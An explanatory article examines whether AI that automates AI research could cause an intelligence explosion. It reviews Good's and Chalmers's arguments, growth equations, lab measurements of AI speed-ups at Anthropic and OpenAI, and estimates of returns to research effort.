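# AI that speeds up AI research: whether it could cause an intelligence explosion, and how fast

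## The claim, and what has to be true for it to hold

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway acceleration in AI progress. AI systems would do research that produces better AI systems, which would then do more research. Computer scientists have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s, and leading AI companies are now working towards its first step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher safely.

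Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that are better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software: algorithms, code, data and ways of working. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

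Older technologies also have feedback loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the research machines take over. When machines do more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of it.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

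The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if every machine can design a better one, the next one may be only slightly better or may take a long time to arrive.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise. He described a chain in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds a more intelligent one, and so on. For the chain to reach superintelligence, each increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and described how it might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence could lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would design a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain would be only about 21%, even if the series never ended.

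The time each improvement takes matters as much as its size. If each machine is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build, ability grows by a steady 10% a year. For an explosion, that yearly percentage has to keep rising, either because the improvements get larger or because each machine takes less time to build.

Chalmers still found the proportionality thesis plausible. He argued that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Turing, who designed the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence for the thesis, which has to hold over successive generations of AI.

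Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. Fast growth often flattens out. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations has since projected a levelling off at around 11 billion. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument is consistent with a burst that flattens after two years, which could still produce many years' worth of AI progress.

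In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the explosion thesis, asked how large a return an AI system gets when it reinvests its abilities in improving itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The course of a nuclear chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies down unless something feeds it. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky did not offer this as evidence that AI would behave the same way. The example shows why so much of the later work tries to measure the strength of the feedback loop, because a very small difference in that strength can determine whether a process fades or takes off.

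### Five meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for quite different things. Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. His *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the competing definitions and related terms from Good onwards. According to a note from METR, some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for an AI system that designs its successor with no human help. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI company and disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

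*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids "intelligence explosion" as a technical term and defines four separate conditions. The table below adds the software intelligence explosion, a term from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 work.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Feedback | What AI produces today goes into building the AI of tomorrow. |
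| Full automation of AI research | AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at no greater cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps getting faster even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. |
| Software intelligence explosion | Better software alone produces a large, self-reinforcing acceleration, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. |
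| Growth to infinity in finite time | AI capability passes every finite level before some definite date. |

The term "intelligence explosion" causes confusion because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth to infinity, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances arriving in months or less.

When an AI company's engineers write code with an AI assistant, AI is already helping to develop AI, which is enough to create feedback. But the company has not fully automated its research as long as those engineers have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

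Full automation of AI research is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and doubling the AI's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers will need twice as long to achieve it, so progress will slow even though no humans are involved. Conversely, AI could help a fixed human staff so much that progress accelerates before the last human task is automated.

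An acceleration can also sustain itself for a while, then stop well short of a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" likely because AI will help more with some parts of model-building than with others. One of their examples is the kernel, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Similarly, if a training process has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computation, AI that eliminates almost all the computation in one stage roughly halves the total. Further progress then depends on the other stage.

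A software intelligence explosion does not require growth to infinity, which is the most demanding condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives an equation under which capability outgrows every exponential but remains finite at any given time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The practical questions are whether an acceleration would sustain itself and how far it would go before something stopped it.

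### What goes into better AI

Answering them means looking at what AI research uses up. The word "compute" stands for computation, or for the chips that supply it.

- People: researchers and engineers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts the staff of the frontier companies at around 10,000 in total, not all of them researchers.
- Training compute produces the final model, for instance in a single run that lasts three months.
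- Experiment compute tests research ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.
- Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or work as researchers. Epoch AI put it at about 44% of OpenAI's total compute in 2025.
- Data is what models learn from, such as text from the internet or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

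Research turns these inputs into algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text took 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019. The efficiency of running a model is separate from training efficiency and determines how many copies a fixed set of chips can support.

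Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly an output responds to an input. It is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.5.

With elasticities, Cunningham and colleagues can state exactly when acceleration sustains itself. In their baseline model, higher algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of further improvement by two routes. The direct route has elasticity *a*: past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The other route runs through AI itself. Higher efficiency raises AI capability, with elasticity *b*, and higher capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms, with elasticity *c*. Elasticities multiply along a route and add up across routes, so the condition is

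*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

The threshold is one because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. If efficiency rises by 1% and yearly improvement rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls. In an invented example with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1.2, the sum is 0.8, and the growth rate gradually falls unless outside inputs grow. If *c* is 2 instead, the sum is 1.2, and each proportional gain comes sooner than the last. If the sum is exactly one, growth is exponential at a steady rate.

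Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close the real feedback loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On their figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see signs that the gain per point has been rising.

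### How large an automated workforce could be

Much of the claim's appeal comes from a short sum. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

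10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or some 20 million researcher-equivalents. The authors allow for a tenfold error either way, which makes the range 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times as much for a day's work, the central figure would drop to 200,000, which is still a very large research staff. The calculation also counts the developer's whole computing capacity, including the part that now serves paying customers.

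Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI, whose earlier version shows how much the result depends on how tokens are converted into human work. Epoch AI started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. Equating those tokens with human thought, at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, gave 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length gave 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it applied only to tasks that AI could already do. An older approach divides the available computation by an estimate of what a human brain performs and gives about 100,000, which is below the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range. Under most of these choices the automated workforce would still be far larger than the human one, but its estimated size depends heavily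 on which choice is made.

This workforce could also grow without new chips. When models become twice as efficient to run, the same hardware supports twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The population of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Ord calls this a labour explosion, since the workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

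More researchers do not necessarily produce proportionately more progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is likely true, but it does not settle how much adding researchers would speed progress up. Chips would sit idle if nine in ten researchers left, whereas millions of new researchers would have to compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

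### What could stop the loop

Several frictions stand between a huge automated workforce and an explosion:

- Ideas may get harder to find, so that each gain costs more research than the previous gain made available.
- Researchers who work at the same time may duplicate one another's efforts or fail to divide a problem into parts.
- Experiments need compute, and a fixed stock of chips may limit how many ideas anyone can test.
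- Useful data may run short, especially in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive.
- A few tasks that AI cannot do may hold up all the others.
- Some steps, above all long training runs, take time however many researchers are waiting for the result.
- People may choose to slow or prevent the process, or a disaster may interrupt it, and Chalmers considered obstacles of this sort the most serious of all.

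## How much AI speeds up AI research now

Inside an AI company, "twice as fast with AI" can mean three things. An engineer may finish one task, such as fixing a bug, in half the time. The whole staff may do twice as much work in a month. Or the company's models may improve twice as fast as they would have without AI help. The gain usually shrinks at each step from tasks to staff to AI progress, so a huge speed-up on some tasks can result in only a modest speed-up in AI progress.

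### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose coding is 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours contained 40 hours of coding. It now contains 4, and the other 60 hours stay as they were, so the project takes 64 hours and goes 100 ÷ 64 = 1.56 times faster. In general, if a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ [(1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*].

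If coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of research work, even instant coding would leave the other 60, so research could go at most 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an example at the company, where engineers now merge so much code, most of it written by Anthropic's model Claude, that human code review has become a bottleneck.

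The formula assumes that every project keeps the same mix of coding and other work. When code becomes easier to write, researchers may write more of it, for instance a program to check results they used to check by eye. Research as a whole can then speed up by more than the formula implies.

AI research uses computation as well as staff, so Cunningham and colleagues need another step to get from the staff's output to AI progress. They use the economic rule that an input's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, equals its share of total spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on staff and $200 million on computation. If it spends its money well, the last dollar on staff buys as much research as the last dollar on computation, since otherwise it would move money from one to the other. Suppose also that 1% more of both yields 1% more research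 effort. That would cost an extra $3 million, including $1 million for staff. Because every dollar buys the same amount, the staff's $1 million accounts for a third of the gain, so 1% more labour yields a third of a per cent more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so a third is a realistic share for labor. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to staff output stays at one third, doubling the staff's output raises total research effort by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). To double research effort, the staff would have to become eight times as productive.

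The rule can fail in several ways. A company may misjudge what chips are worth, so that its spending reflects only what its managers believe. It may also be unable to buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. The rule also describes small changes, whereas AI may multiply the staff's output several times over while the stock of chips stays the same. If researchers and chips are complements, labour's elasticity falls as labour becomes plentiful, and doubling labour adds less than 26%; if they are substitutes, it adds more. The 2024 share is also going out of date, because laboratories now spend heavily on running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much.

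### What the laboratories count

The largest figures come from single tasks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. In one case from daily work, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days.

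Company-wide figures mostly measure activity. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code by itself. Anthropic counts the lines in production that its records attribute to Claude. This count is probably too low, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

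The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900, the AI share is 90% whether the 900 lines are vital or useless. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this point in 2025 and guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce large amounts of low-value code.

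Code per person has the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports two newer figures from the company's October securities filing. Claude's share of code contributions had passed 90%, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Useful work per engineer is unlikely to have grown more than fivefold in one quarter. People have probably also begun to use code more freely.

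Anthropic and OpenAI both report how long their agents run. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI reports that until June, agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than the staff worked, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every human workday. OpenAI counts any eight hours of running time as an agent's workday, whatever the agent achieved.

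Agents also produce more than people can read. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have started building tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools.

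OpenAI's spending on agents is a better sign of their value than their running time, because the company could use the same chips for experiments and evidently believes that the agents help. By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

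OpenAI also counts experiments, which are closer to research than lines of code are. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's stock of chips had also grown greatly since the count began in January 2025, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the increase came from AI help.

Success rates measure what agents can do on the tasks that staff give them. On the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. OpenAI's agents also improved between January and July, but someone still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

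To see which parts of research the agents do, OpenAI sorted their output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks. The list has six categories, ranging from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agents did more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of the researchers' effort.

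In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure automation across the whole research process. The company divided its research and development into 378 task categories and had its own models rate how far AI led the work in each. Chan and colleagues report that, on this measure, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

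Converting that 26% degree of automation into a speed-up requires further assumptions. If the automated work used to fill 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, the fixed-share formula gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people still lead. It could be lower if supervising Claude takes a lot of time or if the models overestimate their own contribution.

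### What eight times as much code is worth

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code. He assumed coding took half their time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times as much research.

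The fixed-share formula gives a much lower answer: if coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the work as a whole becomes only 1.78 times faster. But the formula also keeps the ratio of code to other work fixed, so even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of code a researcher produces, and Anthropic measured an eightfold rise. Either its researchers now put far more code into each piece of research, presumably because they find it useful, or the new code is worth less per line than the old.

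Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily code can substitute for a researcher's other work. Each row of the table fits the eightfold rise in code.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

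Kwa's estimates depend little on how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain the eightfold rise, and that speed-up would free many hours for other work. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers would then spend most of their time coding. When Kwa allowed AI to speed up routine code more than high-stakes code, his estimates fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

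Kwa points out that this stability is partly a coincidence, because the effects cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold. They do not cancel at the third-quarter figure of 45-fold, where the same equations give a labour speed-up of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12.2 if σ is 2. Lines of code are therefore a much poorer guide to research output than they were in the spring.

Even the spring estimate holds only if a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task. The comparison included only ten developers, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's new code is wordier by the same 1.8 times, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the labour speed-up to about 2.

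People also use AI to write code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic lists it among the work that would not have happened without AI. The fixes were useful, but surely worth less than four years of an engineer's time, because otherwise someone would have started on them earlier.

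Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate leaves out any help with reading, planning or writing. If that work were sped up 1.3-fold, the simple model's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### What staff report and what trials find

Another way to measure the speed-up of labour is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the barely useful code. This is the fourfold figure in the Mythos Preview system card, the report Anthropic published with the model.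 Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust such answers. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without it. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial tested an earlier generation of tools, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) raised the same problem in its review of an earlier staff survey, which appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and it also criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions.

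Later measurements suggest that AI speeds developers up. A follow-up study by METR found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. According to Kwa, developers now prefer AI too strongly for a randomised trial to be possible. In spring 2026 METR surveyed technical workers instead, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, respondents reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The respondents had a wide range of jobs, so researchers at a leading laboratory, with early access to the best models, may well gain more.

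A labour speed-up by a factor of two to three best fits this evidence for Anthropic's researchers in the first half of 2026. That is higher than technical workers in general report, lower than Anthropic's staff report, and consistent with Kwa's calculation from code. The models released since then are stronger, so the speed-up is probably larger now.

A lower estimate also implies a weaker feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues spread the self-reported fourfold gain over the 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. That gave them a gain of 9% per point, which is already below their 15% threshold. If the total gain is 2.5-fold instead, the gain per point drops to about 6%.

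### From the staff's output to AI progress

Anthropic has never reported that AI doubles the pace of its progress. The Mythos Preview system card put the speedup "well short of" a sustained doubling, and found it mostly in engineering and less in research judgement. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company still did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. But it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

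AI progress could be less than twice as fast even if staff are four times as productive. Estimates of how much a productivity gain speeds up progress differ more than tenfold. Anthropic claims that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this claim.

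| Basis of the estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Formula by Ryan Greenblatt, as applied by Kwa | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research's guess | about 5 |
| The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, as Redwood Research reads it | about 8 |
| Labour's elasticity fixed at one third | 8 |
| Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood Research reads it | about 40 |

Apart from Anthropic's, these estimates describe the same people working faster, which helps more than hiring extra people because it adds no duplicated work. Anthropic's figure looks too pessimistic if it also describes the same people working faster. It implies an elasticity of less than 0.2, which means a company whose researchers all worked ten times faster would progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

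Greenblatt's formula raises labour to the power 0.55 and computation to the power 0.45. Kwa's central estimate that AI multiplies labour by 2.5 then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.4 times with a labour elasticity of one third instead of 0.55. A speed-up between these two numbers is a reasonable guess for Anthropic in mid-2026, and it fits the company's statement that it had not reached two. This guess is inferred from how much the staff produced, since nobody has observed how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

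Estimates of this kind are already influential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026 and gave as its main reason an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

Outsiders have examined the evidence closely once, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Publishing that evidence might not have settled much, because much of it had several plausible readings and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

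AI progress on benchmarks has sped up since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. According to Anthropic's June report, the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, down from every seven.

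That acceleration is unlikely to have come from AI help with research, because it began ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

The effect of having more chips could also mask the effect of AI or be mistaken for it. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year even if staff become no more productive. A laboratory could therefore progress faster each year without any help from its own models.

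Separating the causes would take an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI labour in place of human labour, and cheapest to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

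## Diminishing returns: whether each gain pays for the next

When AI systems do the research, each gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce, but it also leaves one fewer improvement to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of improvements that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The next improvement will probably take more work, so progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work each improvement requires.

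### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with an equation that economists have used since the 1990s to study how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, for instance its algorithmic efficiency. *E* is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast *A* improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

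growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the rate at which the same staff make progress. If β is 0.5, doubling *A* cuts that rate by 29%, and if β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate work or cannot start until others have finished. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

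If *A* has doubled and a company wants to keep the same growth rate, E^λ has to rise by a factor of 2^β, so the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so this factor equals 2^(1/r). The company needs four times as many researchers if r is 0.5, twice as many if r is 1, and about 1.4 times as many if r is 2.

A company that relies on people has to hire them. Under full automation, with a fixed stock of chips, the extra researchers come from more efficient software. *E* is then proportional to *A*, or E = kA for some constant *k*, and the growth rate becomes

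growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate of *A* rises as *A* rises only if λ is greater than β, which means r > 1. When *A* doubles, the company needs 2^(1/r) times as many researchers to keep the growth rate constant. It gets twice as many, which is more than it needs if r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues' condition, *a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1, gives the same result if *a* is 1 − β and *b* × *c* is λ.

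### Fading, steady and accelerating progress

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate the three possible outcomes by imagining a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers.

If r is below 1, progress slows. Suppose each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.63. The second doubling needs six papers, which two AI researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four write in 4.5 months. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

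If r is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to write them. Every doubling therefore takes two months, and growth is exponential.

If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which makes r about 1.7. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series would be over within eight months. No real system can double infinitely many times, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point.

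Progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought very roughly compares that gain to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which includes the effect of more and better chips. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

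### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the equation also applies when people do the work. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, farming and drug development has taken substantially more research labour over time.

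This does not mean that r is below 1 in those fields. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. On these estimates, each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computation five to seven times. An r of 5 implies that each halving takes 15% more effort than the last, so chip research has got harder, but far more slowly than chips have improved. Davidson's figures may be somewhat too high, and they count spending on equipment as well as people, which gives a higher r than extra labour alone would.

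For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of only about 0.32. They measured progress by productivity, and effort by dividing research-related investment by the wages of highly educated workers. Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data with a different method and got about 0.25, but they found only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step, so it is very hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, some 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations. The low estimate for the economy is therefore weak evidence that r is low for AI.

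Computer chess is a closer comparison and has much better data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its rating gains into efficiency gains by treating 100 rating points as equivalent to about a doubling of computing speed. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the network that Stockfish's developers use to try out changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

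The chess data also show that the simple method can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The method works when growth in effort and efficiency has become steady, but in chess it had not, partly because of a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

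Most other fields of software have no such detailed record. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. They measured effort by counting how many different people had written papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They began with a very wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using the data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same method in 2025 and added language models.

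| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computation needed to play at a given level | Tests per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Efficiency of solving programs | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Computation needed for training | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
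| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed for training | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Computation needed for training | Authors | about 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Efficiency of solving programs | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

All the ranges except the one for chess are 90% intervals. Ho and Whitfill also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues report central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for the three AI fields, with the intervals for vision and reinforcement learning both extending below 1.

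Most of these central values are above 1, but five of the six come from the same method and the same kind of author count, so a flaw in either would affect all five. The only field with detailed data has the lowest estimate. It is also the only field where "effort" means computer tests, which would not automatically increase if a company had more AI researchers but the same chips.

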